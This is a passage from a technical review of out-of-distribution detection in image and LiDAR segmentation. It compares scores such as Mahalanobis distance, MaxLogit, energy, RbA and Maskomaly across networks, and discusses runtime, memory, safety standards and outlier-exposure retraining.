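In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) extended the study to a second Swin UNETR and two versions of nnU-Net, a convolutional segmenter that configures itself for each dataset. One of the nnU-Nets worked on computed tomography (CT) scans. The team also tried nearest-neighbour distances on features shrunk by averaging adjacent values. The table gives the AUROC of each method's best configuration.

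| Network and test scans | OOD scans | Mahalanobis, original features | Mahalanobis after PCA | Nearest neighbour, averaged features | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, first MRI set | 14 of 27 | 48% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Swin UNETR, second MRI set | 7 of 352 | 53% | 85% | 87% | 57% |
| nnU-Net, second MRI set | 349 of 352 | 69% | 96% | 98% | 45% |
| nnU-Net, CT | 22 of 248 | 41% | 56% | 54% | 72% |

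PCA improved the Mahalanobis distance on every network, but MSP averaged over the scan performed best on the first MRI set and on CT. MSP was close to chance on the second MRI set. Some of the high figures also come from very few cases. For the nnU-Net on MRI, only three scans counted as in-distribution. For the second Swin UNETR, only one scan reached a Dice coefficient of 95%, so its threshold was 80%.

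Nearest-neighbour distances were more practical on the original features because they need no covariance matrix. For the nnU-Net on MRI, scoring all 352 scans took 7 seconds instead of more than an hour, and AUROC rose from 69% to 96%. However, a hospital using this method must store a feature vector for every training scan, which raises questions about patient privacy.

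## What model-agnostic means, and how much results depend on the classifier

Papers often present post-hoc scores as model-agnostic, meaning that they work with any segmenter. But "work" can stand for three different claims:

1. **Applicability:** a user can compute the score on segmenters of different architecture and training.
2. **Consistent improvement:** the score beats a baseline, such as MSP, on each of these segmenters.
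3. **Usable accuracy:** on each of them, the score raises few enough false alarms for the task at hand.

"Model-agnostic" here means only that a score can be applied to different models, which can be determined from its formula and the access it needs. Showing that the score consistently improves results requires experiments on several networks. Showing that it is accurate enough to use also requires an error limit, which depends on the application.

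Some results from the previous sections contradict the two stronger claims. On one of the three ImageNet networks that Shijo and colleagues tested, MaxLogit and energy both had a higher FPR95 than MSP. On RoadAnomaly, all five output scores had an FPR95 of about 70% with a DeepLabv3+ network, which means more than half a million falsely flagged pixels in a 1,280 by 720 photograph.

Even applicability is less simple than it looks, because the same formula can measure different things on different networks. This happens with mask classifiers.

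### How mask classification builds a logit

An ordinary segmenter computes each logit directly from a pixel's feature vector. A mask classifier proposes regions, classifies each one, and then computes values for individual pixels. Mask2Former, as described in *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022), has three parts. A backbone extracts image features at several scales. A pixel decoder turns them into a detailed map with one feature vector per pixel. A transformer decoder then updates 100 "object queries", learned vectors that each come to represent one candidate region.

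Every query *n* produces two outputs:

- **A mask.** The network multiplies the query's vector with each pixel's feature vector and applies a sigmoid. The result, Mₙ, lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how strongly the pixel belongs to the region.
- **Class probabilities.** A softmax gives the probability Pₙ(k) that the region shows class k. One of the options is "no object", which the network leaves out when it assembles the segmentation.

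The value that serves as a pixel's logit for class k is a weighted sum over all queries:

Lₖ = Σₙ Pₙ(k) · Mₙ

Suppose one query is 98% "road" and another is 95% "person", with the rest of their probability on "no object". At an ordinary road pixel, the road mask is 0.99 and the person mask is 0, so the road logit is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97 and the person logit is 0. At a pixel on the dog, the road mask is 0.1 and the person mask is 0.2, so the logits are 0.10 for road and 0.19 for person. The network labels the dog "person" because that logit is the highest, but both logits are low.

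### Why MaxLogit and energy change their meaning

Lₖ is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so unlike the logits of an ordinary segmenter, it can never be negative. A value of zero means that no query assigns the pixel to class k. The network cannot add a constant to all the logits of a pixel, and the training loss pushes each matched mask towards 1 inside its region and 0 outside. On a mask classifier, MaxLogit therefore measures the strongest support for any class on a scale with a fixed zero, without the arbitrary offset that can distort it on an ordinary network.

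The energy score changes even more. On an ordinary network, the largest logit dominates log-sum-exp because the exponential magnifies differences between logits. On a mask classifier with 19 classes, log-sum-exp is 2.94 for a pixel with no support for any class and 3.03 for a pixel whose logits are 1 for one class and 0 for the others. The exponential curve is fairly straight between 0 and 1, so energy ranks pixels roughly by the sum of their logits instead of by the largest.

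The narrow range of energy matters only when energy is combined with another score. SupLID multiplies log-sum-exp by an estimate of local dimensionality. If log-sum-exp always lies between about 2.94 and 3.03, the product depends almost entirely on the dimensionality estimate, unless the user rescales the energy first.

MSP is ambiguous on a mask classifier. Applying softmax to the 19 values of Lₖ would give a fully supported class a probability of only 13%, compared with 5% for each class when none has support. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 1 − maxₖ Lₖ and calls it MSP, because a softmax has already produced each query's class probabilities. Up to a constant, this is the score that Nayal and colleagues call MaxLogit, so both rank pixels identically.

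### The Rejected-by-All score

Nayal and colleagues designed a score specifically for mask classifiers. They noticed that individual queries specialise in particular classes. After training Mask2Former on Cityscapes, they ran it on a second driving dataset and counted how often each query predicted each class with high confidence. One query dominated the counts for every known class.

They then tested whether these queries depend on each other by removing all queries except the specialist for one class. Segmentation quality barely changed for most classes, but it fell for rare ones such as train, truck and bus, whose specialists apparently rely on other queries. With these exceptions, the network behaves much like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class.

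The score follows from this in three steps. First, treat each class as a separate yes-or-no decision with probability σ(Lₖ), where σ is a function that maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1. Second, assume that a pixel belongs to exactly one of the K known classes or to an extra class K + 1 for everything unknown. The probability of the extra class is then whatever the known classes leave over:

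p(unknown) = 1 − Σₖ σ(Lₖ)

Third, drop the constant 1, which doesn't affect the ranking, and use the hyperbolic tangent for σ:

RbA = −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ)

The name stands for "Rejected by All", since the score is high only if no known class has support. The score works as a ranking, but it is not a true probability because the sum can exceed 1. For example, a pixel with three logits of 0.5 would have a "probability" of −0.39 of being unknown.

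The main advantage appears at boundaries. The table compares the scores of four typical pixels in a 19-class network, where all unlisted logits are zero.

| Pixel | Logits | MaxLogit score | Energy score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 1.0 | −1.00 | −3.03 | −0.76 |
| Boundary between two known objects | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50 | −3.01 | −0.92 |
| Unclear background | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.30 | −3.00 | −0.87 |
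| Unknown object | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.10 | −2.96 | −0.20 |

All three scores rank the unknown object highest. But MaxLogit gives the boundary and the unclear background much higher scores than the middle of the road, so a low threshold would flag them too. RbA rates both as even more familiar than the road, because it adds up the support for all classes. The hyperbolic tangent strengthens this effect because it flattens as its input grows, so two logits of 0.5 contribute more than a single logit of 1.

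Adding up support can also miss an unknown object that resembles several known classes, because the object gets some support from each, just as a boundary pixel does. Nayal and colleagues show failures on tractors and boats, which resemble known vehicles. Their system also classified distant animals as pedestrians and a toy car on the road as a real one.

The choice of formula matters less than the choice of network. On RoadAnomaly, RbA had an AP of 78.5% and an FPR95 of 11.8%, while MaxLogit on the same trained Mask2Former had 77.3% and 16.9%. The difference in false alarms was larger on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where FPR95 was 10.6% for RbA and 22.1% for MaxLogit. With the DeepLabv3+ network of Udayangani and colleagues, MaxLogit had an AP of only 19.1% and an FPR95 of 70.3% on RoadAnomaly. Moving from that network to this Mask2Former raised MaxLogit's AP by 58 points, while changing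 the formula on DeepLabv3+ never changed AP by more than four points.

### The same score on five backbones

Mask classification may not explain this jump, because the two networks also have different backbones. The Mask2Former uses Swin-B, a large transformer, while DeepLabv3+ is a convolutional network. Nayal and colleagues also trained their Mask2Former with four other backbones and computed RbA on each. None of the networks in this table saw any outlier images in training. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, both in per cent.

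| Backbone | Type | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | Convolutional | 21.6 / 90.0 | 24.8 / 76.3 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 38.1 / 82.7 | 30.1 / 26.3 |
| Multiscale ViT | Transformer | 57.2 / 85.8 | 47.8 / 59.8 |
| Mix Transformer | Transformer | 65.7 / 24.6 | 40.3 / 23.0 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 |

FPR95 on RoadAnomaly ranges from 11.8% to 90.0% across the rows, even though they all use the same score, type of segmenter and known classes. With a WideResNet-38 backbone, RbA on Mask2Former flags nearly every known pixel when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the same paper, plain MSP on an ordinary segmenter with ResNet-101 had an AP of 20.6% and an FPR95 of 68.4%. Compared with that baseline, mask classification and RbA together had a higher AP on the same type of backbone, but caused more false alarms at high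 recall.

The transformers have a higher AP than the convolutional networks on both datasets, but they don't always have a lower FPR95. Multiscale ViT, for example, has quite a high AP on RoadAnomaly but ranks some unknown pixels among the most familiar parts of the image.

All five networks used the same training settings. If these suit Swin-B best, the other backbones could do somewhat better with settings tuned for them. That might narrow the gaps but seems unlikely to close a difference of 78 percentage points.

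### Why two studies of Mask2Former disagree

Rai and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about plain Mask2Former. Their first paper reports that simply using MSP on it does not give good results, and the extended version, *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023), repeats the finding. Their MSP and the MaxLogit of Nayal and colleagues rank pixels identically, so the difference in formula cannot explain the disagreement. The table compares both groups' results on the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

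| Study | Backbone | Decoder layers | Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 9 | Largest logit | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Rai and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 9 | Largest logit | 9.1% | 45.8% |
| Rai and colleagues | Swin-T | 9 | Largest logit | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| Rai and colleagues | Swin-S | 9 | Largest logit | 31.0% | 36.8% |
| Nayal and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 1 | RbA | 30.1% | 26.3% |
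| Nayal and colleagues | Swin-B | 1 | Largest logit | 58.5% | 22.1% |

The backbone explains part of the difference. Rai and colleagues mostly used ResNet-50, and their results improve with the Swin transformers. Of these, Swin-T and Swin-S are smaller than Swin-B. But even with ResNet-101, the two studies differ by 21 points of AP, which is probably more than the change from largest logit to RbA can explain.

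Nayal and colleagues also trained their Mask2Former with one transformer decoder layer instead of the standard nine. When they varied this number, more layers improved segmentation on Cityscapes but worsened detection on RoadAnomaly. They argue that extra layers make the masks more precise but the class predictions less reliable, and that detection depends more on the class predictions.

Rai and colleagues point to a different part of the decoder. In each layer, a query draws information only from pixels inside its current mask, which the Mask2Former design calls masked attention. An unknown object that lies outside every mask then gets little attention from any query. They tested this by training three versions of the network with a ResNet-50 backbone:

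| Where queries draw information from | mIoU on Cityscapes | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 76.4% | 20.3% | 89.4% |
| Inside the current mask | 77.4% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Inside and outside, in two separate steps | 80.5% | 32.4% | 26.0% |

Restricting attention to the mask improved segmentation by one point but cut AP in half. The third version, which became part of the proposed method, improved all three measures. A single decoder layer applies the restriction only once, which may be another reason the shallow network detects unknown objects better. Neither study varied the backbone, the depth and the type of attention together, so the size of each effect is unknown.

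The RbA formula is post-hoc, so it can be added to an existing network. However, the published results come from a network whose designers had already adapted it to detection, and a standard Mask2Former with nine layers would probably do worse. For this reason, *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) lists RbA as a method that requires retraining, even without outlier images.

The evidence for using a single layer also comes from RoadAnomaly, so the main results on that dataset may somewhat overstate performance. The hidden test set of the SMIYC obstacle track provides a more independent check. On it, RbA without outlier images had an AP of 87.8% and an FPR95 of 3.3%.

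Mask classification is also supposed to find objects as whole regions, which should raise its component-level F1 score. Rai and colleagues compared the F1 scores of plain Mask2Former and ordinary MSP. Mask2Former scored 15.3% on the SMIYC anomaly track, compared with 5.4% for MSP, but 4.8% on the obstacle track, compared with 6.3% for MSP. Masks thus helped with the larger objects, but not with small ones on the road.

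### Nearest-neighbour scores on two networks

Scores based on features depend on the network at least as strongly. In the SupLID study, the plain nearest-neighbour distance had an AP of 17.0% on RoadAnomaly. For cDNP, which also relies on nearest neighbours, Galesso and colleagues reported 85.6% on the same images. The two systems differ in several ways:

| | SupLID study | cDNP |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepLabv3+, convolutional | Vision transformer |
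| Features | 304 entries, one vector per superpixel | "Key" vectors of the last encoder layer, one per 16 × 16 pixels |
| Reference set | 7,600 vectors, the most central of each class | 100,000 vectors, chosen to represent the whole training set |
| Final score | Distance only | Distance plus energy |

Adding energy explains almost none of the gap, since it raised AP by only 0.3 points in Galesso and colleagues' smaller transformer.

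Much of the difference in results comes from the network itself. Energy doesn't use a reference set, yet its AP on RoadAnomaly was 19.5% with DeepLabv3+ and 56.4% with the smaller transformer, so even the transformer's logits separate unknown objects much better.

The benefit from the distance also changed, from 23 points of AP above energy with the transformer to 2.5 points below it with DeepLabv3+. SupLID's narrow reference set probably explains some of this difference, but Galesso and colleagues also found much smaller gains on convolutional networks with their own reference set, so the network must explain some of it too.

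A nearest-neighbour distance can therefore be applied to both networks, but these results don't show a consistent improvement. Measuring how much of the gap remains would require an experiment with the same reference set and the same kind of layer on both networks.

### Five scores on five LiDAR networks

A more direct test is to compute the same scores on several networks trained with the same data. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) did this for three-dimensional segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to each point in a point cloud instead of each pixel in an image. The points came from a car-mounted LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

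The dataset contains 52 driving scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Some scenes contain unknown objects such as ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts, but the networks were trained only on scenes without them. Three of the networks used LiDAR alone and two also used a camera. The table gives the AUROC of each score on the test scenes, where 50% corresponds to guessing.

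| Network | MSP | Entropy | MaxLogit | Energy | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | 26.4% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 37.9% | 89.8% |
| LCPS, LiDAR only | 78.8% | 79.8% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Mask4Former3D | 79.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| LCPS with camera | 77.8% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 61.7% |
| Mask4Former3D with camera | 70.4% | 66.9% | 60.4% | 47.3% | 45.4% |

No score beats MSP on every network. MaxLogit, energy and RbA beat it only on P3Former, and entropy beats it on three of the five networks. RbA is by far the best score on P3Former but the worst on three other networks.

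Energy's AUROC is below 50% on three networks, so it tends to give unknown points lower OOD scores than known ones. On P3Former, energy also fell below chance on the validation scenes, with an AUROC of 46.5%, so the problem there is not specific to the test scenes. MSP did even worse on P3Former, with an AUROC of 26.4%. Reversing the sign of its score would raise that to 73.6%, but a user without examples of unknown objects couldn't know to reverse it.

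The results are also too inaccurate to be usable. The lowest FPR95 of any post-hoc score was 45.9%, for RbA on P3Former. The highest AP was 12.6%, for RbA on Mask4Former3D, but its FPR95 was 100%, so catching 95% of the unknown points would mean flagging the entire scene. This can happen when a score ranks some unknown points very high but gives at least one in twenty unknown points the lowest possible value. LIDO, a network designed for both segmentation and anomaly detection, did better, with an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR95 of 32.7%.

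Adding a camera to Mask4Former3D improved its segmentation of ordinary scenes but lowered the AUROC of all five out-of-distribution scores. Someone who sees the new version as simply an upgrade might keep the old detector without realizing that it now works less well.

These results do not apply directly to camera images. LiDAR points are sparse, and the five networks were already weak on known classes in the test scenes, with an mIoU between 28% and 34%. Difficult scenes may have caused some of the failures. But all the networks were tested on the same scenes, so difficulty alone cannot explain why the ranking of the scores changes between networks.

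### Post-hoc methods tied to one network

Some methods leave the segmenter unchanged but do not even meet the first claim, applicability. Maskomaly, by Ackermann and Sakaridis, works only with mask classifiers, because it needs the individual masks. It starts from the observation that some queries of an ordinary Mask2Former tend to outline unknown objects, although nobody trained them to do so. The network normally discards these masks because their most likely class is "no object". Maskomaly uses them in four steps:

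1. Give each pixel a high "reject" score if no mask of a known class covers it with confidence.
2. Set this score close to zero where the masks of two known classes overlap, which removes false alarms along boundaries.
3. Give each pixel a high "accept" score if one of the anomaly-sensitive queries covers it and assigns a high probability to "no object".
4. Add the two scores, with a weight of 0.6 for "reject" and 0.4 for "accept".

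Class probabilities alone do not show which queries respond to anomalies, because many other queries labelled "no object" produce masks that contain only noise. Ackermann and Sakaridis therefore compare every query's masks with the labelled anomalies in the ten public images of the SMIYC anomaly track and keep the queries whose average overlap exceeds 25%. Maskomaly requires no training, but it needs labelled examples of unknown objects for each new network.

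On RoadAnomaly, the first two steps alone had an AP of 45.5% and an FPR95 of 15.7%. Adding the anomaly-sensitive queries raised AP to 63.2%. Also treating certain masks of ambiguous ground as known raised it to 70.9% and lowered FPR95 to 11.9%. On the hidden SMIYC anomaly test, the full method reached an AP of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 6.9%, compared with 58.4% and 23.4% for the first two steps. Much of its performance there therefore depends on queries and masks that Ackermann and Sakaridis selected for this network using the public images.

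They also looked for such queries in Mask2Former networks with ResNet-101, Swin-S, Swin-B and Swin-L backbones, and in each network found masks that overlapped with anomalies by more than 40%. The approach may therefore transfer to other mask classifiers that are large enough, but the user has to identify the right queries for each one.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* builds on Maskomaly with a method called RAAS. RAAS fixes its queries in advance, using queries 31, 32, 49 and 83 for anomalies and the 20th query for the road. It draws a filled outline around the road mask and finds gaps inside it, since an obstacle leaves a hole in the mask. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. The region gets an anomaly score of 0.05 if a class matches with confidence above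 0.8, and 0.99 otherwise.

This works well for small obstacles. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, RAAS had an AP of 67.4% and an FPR95 of 11.2%, compared with 17.2% and 35.7% for Maskomaly in the same paper's reproduction. On RoadAnomaly, where objects are larger and more varied, RAAS raised AP by only two points and left FPR95 at 28.9%. That is far above the 11.9% that Ackermann and Sakaridis had reported for Maskomaly on the same dataset, although both papers used Mask2Former with a Swin-L backbone. A user may therefore not obtain the published error rate, even with the same method and type of network.

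The paper calls RAAS "plug-and-play", which is true only for the network it was built on. RAAS relies on specific queries, which an ordinary segmenter doesn't have. A second Mask2Former has 100 queries, but their numbering has no fixed meaning, so after a new training run query 49 might represent buildings. The user would then have to identify the road query from its predictions, which is easy, and the anomaly queries from labelled anomalies, which may not be available.

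## Which deployment constraints post-hoc scoring meets, and at what cost in accuracy

A company may be unable to retrain a segmenter already running in thousands of vehicles, because it lacks the training images or because the supplier delivered a packaged model that it cannot open. The table below shows which families of score are still available under seven common constraints. "Yes" means the family meets the constraint, provided the user sets it up without looking at anomalies.

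| Family | No retraining | Same class predictions | No examples of unknown objects | One forward pass | Little extra memory | No training data | No access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MaxLogit, energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs logits |
| Standardised max logits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needed once | Needs logits |
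| ODIN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Needs gradients |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Needs dropout layers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needed once | Needs features |
| Nearest neighbours, SupLID | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Needed once, vectors kept | Needs features |
| Trained module on a frozen segmenter | Module only | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Usually | No | Needs features |
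| Fine-tuning with outliers | No | Not guaranteed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Needs weights |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, randomly switching off some activations each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. Like ODIN, it meets the second constraint only if the system takes its class labels from an ordinary run.

"Needed once" means that the user needs training images only during setup, to compute statistics or reference vectors.

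Only MSP and entropy meet all seven constraints, and they had the lowest average AP of the five output scores compared earlier on DeepLabv3+.

Outlier exposure, which means training with example images of unknown objects, doesn't require photographs of real road hazards. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) introduces PEBAL, which trains on objects from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. PEBAL also learned effectively from a single COCO class, even one such as laptops or dining tables.

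Retraining also needs little computing time. PEBAL adjusts 1.3 million parameters and takes about 12 minutes per pass through the training data on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics processor (GPU). MetaOOD, which trains the network to have high entropy on outliers, adjusts 137.1 million and takes about 26 minutes. The testing that has to follow retraining is probably the main burden.

### Running time on one network

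*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which introduced MetaOOD, compares the running times of several scores on the same image and network architecture.

| Score | Time per image |
|---|---|
| MSP | 1.5 s |
| Entropy | 2.4 s |
| ODIN | 19.6 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 33.5 s |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 72 s |

ODIN took 13 times as long as MSP, and Monte Carlo dropout 22 times as long. The Mahalanobis distance was the slowest even though it needs only one forward pass, so a score can meet the one-pass constraint and still be far too slow.

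Part of this may be due to the implementation. With 304 features and 19 classes, applying the Mahalanobis formula separately for each class takes about 1.8 million multiplications per pixel, or 3.7 trillion for an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Because the matrix Σ⁻¹ is the same for every class, a program can instead transform each feature vector once and then compute 19 Euclidean distances. This takes about 98,000 multiplications per pixel, 18 times fewer.

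Simple output scores add very little to the network's running time. *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* (2023) calls MSP, energy and SML "computation-free" and lists one speed for all three. The paper's own detector, a trained module that estimates probability densities, increases model size by up to 8% and reduces the number of images processed per second by 5% to 44%, depending on the network.

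Times from different papers are not directly comparable. MetaOOD took 2.4 seconds per image in its own paper but 0.85 seconds in the PEBAL paper. The PEBAL paper also reports 0.55 seconds for PEBAL and 1.95 seconds for SynBoost, which generates a new version of the image from the predicted classes and looks for differences from the original.

Udayangani and colleagues measured much shorter times on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. Five of the six methods they timed, including SupLID, took 31 to 46 milliseconds per image, and the sixth took 989. SupLID's extra steps therefore add at most about 15 milliseconds to the fastest time. Udayangani and colleagues describe this overhead as small and much lower than that of reconstruction methods such as SynBoost.

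### How much memory the scores need

Output scores need little or no stored reference data. Feature-based scores need more memory, but the reference set is not always the largest part of it. The following estimates assume four bytes per number, 19 classes and an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels.

| Stored item | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis means and covariance, 304 features | 98,192 | 0.4 MB |
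| SupLID reference set, 7,600 vectors | 2.3 million | 9 MB |
| One score per pixel | 2.1 million | 8 MB |
| Features averaged over 10,500 superpixels | 3.2 million | 13 MB |
| All logits at full resolution | 39.8 million | 159 MB |
| All features at full resolution | 637.5 million | 2.6 GB |

SupLID's reference set is about the size of one score map, so its memory use should rarely be an obstacle. A full-resolution feature map would need about 280 times as much memory as the reference set. Many decoders avoid this by computing features on a coarser grid. At a quarter of the width and height, the map takes 159 MB. An implementation should therefore average the features on the coarse grid instead of enlarging them first.

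Larger reference sets need more memory. The 100,000 vectors of cDNP would take about 307 MB if each had 768 entries, a common size in vision transformers. ODIN stores no reference vectors, but its backward pass must keep the activations of many layers in memory, which an ordinary forward pass can discard as it goes.

### What an A100 figure says about a vehicle computer

At 46 milliseconds per image on an A100, the slower methods in the SupLID comparison process about 22 images per second. They would narrowly miss the target of 25 that de Martino and colleagues set for driving and railway applications. A vehicle computer is much less powerful than an A100 and has to run other software at the same time.

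Measurements on embedded hardware are rare. Chan and colleagues reported the time per image for the methods in their benchmark, but they measured it on a Quadro P6000, a workstation GPU. Zhang and colleagues recommend Energy-Aware NECO for devices with limited resources because it needs only one forward pass, but they give no running times. De Martino and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic measurements of time and energy on embedded vehicle or railway hardware, so they measured both for PixOOD on such hardware.

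PixOOD is the prototype-based detector from the earlier comparison of road-only and full-frame scoring. Its times show how much the scoring step can contribute to the total, but not how much time a score would add to an existing segmenter, because PixOOD has its own frozen backbone. The table gives times per image in milliseconds for a Jetson AGX Orin (an embedded computer) and a desktop GPU. Image size refers to the longer side.

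| Version and image size | Jetson AGX Orin | RTX 4060 desktop GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 640 pixels | 240.2 | 109.4 |
| Optimised, 640 pixels | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| Original, 896 pixels | 447.6 | 205.7 |
| Optimised, 896 pixels | 28.2 | 12.4 |

The original version computed its scores on the CPU, one class at a time, and copied data from the GPU and back for every image. Moving scoring to the GPU reduced the time on the Orin from 234.7 to 62.1 milliseconds. About three quarters of the original time had therefore gone into scoring and copying rather than the neural network.

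For the final version, de Martino and colleagues replaced the scoring formula with a precomputed table of 200 by 200 values per class and compiled the pipeline for the specific GPU. SupLID could have a similar bottleneck, because its superpixel step and nearest-neighbour search are not ordinary network layers. Times measured on an A100 can be used to compare methods on that GPU, but no fixed factor converts them into times for a vehicle computer.

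Much of the speed also comes from small images. On railway scenes with artificial obstacles, reducing the image size from 896 to 640 pixels lowered the AP of the version of PixOOD in the table from 46.8% to 39.5% and raised its FPR95 from 31.6% to 37.4%. The AP of a version with a newer backbone fell much further, from 56.8% at 1,792 pixels to 10.6% at 640. A running time measured at low resolution should therefore not be paired with an accuracy figure from high resolution.

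### Why a validated network stays frozen

Test results apply to a particular set of weights. If a manufacturer tests how reliably a segmenter recognises pedestrians and then retrains it, any pixel's predicted class may change, even in scenes without unknown objects. The manufacturer then has to repeat at least some of the tests to find out whether recognition has become worse.

A post-hoc score doesn't change the class predictions, so earlier evidence about them remains valid. The manufacturer can concentrate on the score and how the vehicle responds to it. These additions can still introduce hazards, since a false alarm may trigger hard braking and the extra computation may delay the segmenter's output.

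A network's features can also change when it moves to other hardware, even if its weights don't. When de Martino and colleagues compiled the backbones of PixOOD for the Orin at reduced numerical precision, one operation became unstable and its output lost almost all similarity to the original. They had to rewrite the operation before compiling. Anyone using class means or reference vectors computed on a workstation should therefore check that the deployed network still produces matching features.

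### Standards and rules on changes and monitoring

Safety standards and laws give some support to this preference for frozen models, but they neither forbid retraining nor exempt post-hoc scores from testing.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a perception system misinterprets an unusual object. It covers the search for unknown hazardous situations before release and monitoring in the field afterwards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives more specific guidance on artificial intelligence in vehicles, from development to operation. An OOD score could contribute to the monitoring both documents describe, but neither prescribes a particular detector.

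The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Whether retraining or adding an alarm counts depends on the case. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

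In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan can include retraining, so the regulatory case for a frozen network is weaker if the manufacturer planned the retraining in advance.

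### How much accuracy outlier exposure adds

The benefit of outlier exposure can be large. Udayangani and colleagues compared post-hoc scores on an ordinary DeepLabv3+ with networks retrained on outliers. Each table cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent. The SMIYC columns show results on the official tests, which have hidden labels.

| Method | Outlier training | RoadAnomaly | SMIYC anomaly | SMIYC obstacle |
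|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 19.5 / 70.2 | 33.7 / 73.0 | 24.8 / 15.5 |
| SupLID | No | 30.3 / 52.5 | 55.8 / 35.5 | 59.8 / 11.7 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 45.1 / 44.6 | 49.3 / 40.7 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| MetaOOD | Yes | 85.2 / 10.9 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 84.9 / 0.8 |
| RPL | Yes | 71.6 / 17.7 | 83.5 / 11.7 | 86.0 / 0.6 |

On RoadAnomaly, SupLID has the lowest FPR95 of the post-hoc scores tested on this network, at 52.5%, but RPL reaches 17.7% and MetaOOD 10.9%. The relative gap is larger on the obstacle track, where SupLID flags about 20 times as many known pixels as RPL.

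Outlier exposure does not always outperform post-hoc scoring, however. On both hidden tests, SupLID on the ordinary network has a higher AP and a lower FPR95 than PEBAL, which trains with outliers. How a method uses the outliers evidently matters a great deal.

A better network can also close the gap without training on outliers. On RoadAnomaly, post-hoc RbA with a Swin-B backbone had a lower FPR95 than RPL on DeepLabv3+. This only helps a company that can still choose its segmenter.

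Nayal and colleagues also fine-tuned Mask2Former with outliers for each of their five backbones, which shows how the benefit of fine-tuning varies by backbone when the score stays the same. The figures are for RbA on RoadAnomaly, again with AP first.

| Backbone | Post-hoc | After outlier fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | 21.6 / 90.0 | 52.0 / 43.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 / 82.7 | 61.9 / 37.2 |
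| Multiscale ViT | 57.2 / 85.8 | 73.1 / 24.9 |
| Mix Transformer | 65.7 / 24.6 | 78.1 / 12.4 |
| Swin-B | 78.5 / 11.8 | 85.4 / 6.9 |

Fine-tuning improved both measures on every backbone. It lowered FPR95 by 46 percentage points with WideResNet-38 but by only five with Swin-B, which had little room to improve. Leaving the network frozen therefore sacrifices the most performance when the network separates known from unknown objects poorly to begin with. Even after fine-tuning, WideResNet-38 performed much worse than Swin-B did without fine-tuning.

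### What retraining does to the known classes

Outlier training can make a segmenter worse at its original task. Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned the same trained Mask2Former in three ways and remeasured its mIoU on Cityscapes. The last two columns give AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Method | mIoU | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, MaxLogit | 82.3% | 77.3 / 16.9 | 58.5 / 22.1 |
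| PEBAL | 75.3% | 79.0 / 7.2 | 62.7 / 25.6 |
| DenseHybrid | 80.3% | 78.6 / 12.3 | 36.9 / 21.1 |
| RbA with fine-tuning | 82.2% | 85.4 / 6.9 | 70.8 / 6.3 |

PEBAL more than halved the false alarms on RoadAnomaly but reduced mIoU by seven points. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it had a higher FPR95 than plain MaxLogit. DenseHybrid, another method that trains on outliers, reduced mIoU by two points, and its AP on Fishyscapes fell by more than 21 points. Both methods were designed for other segmenters, which may partly explain these results.

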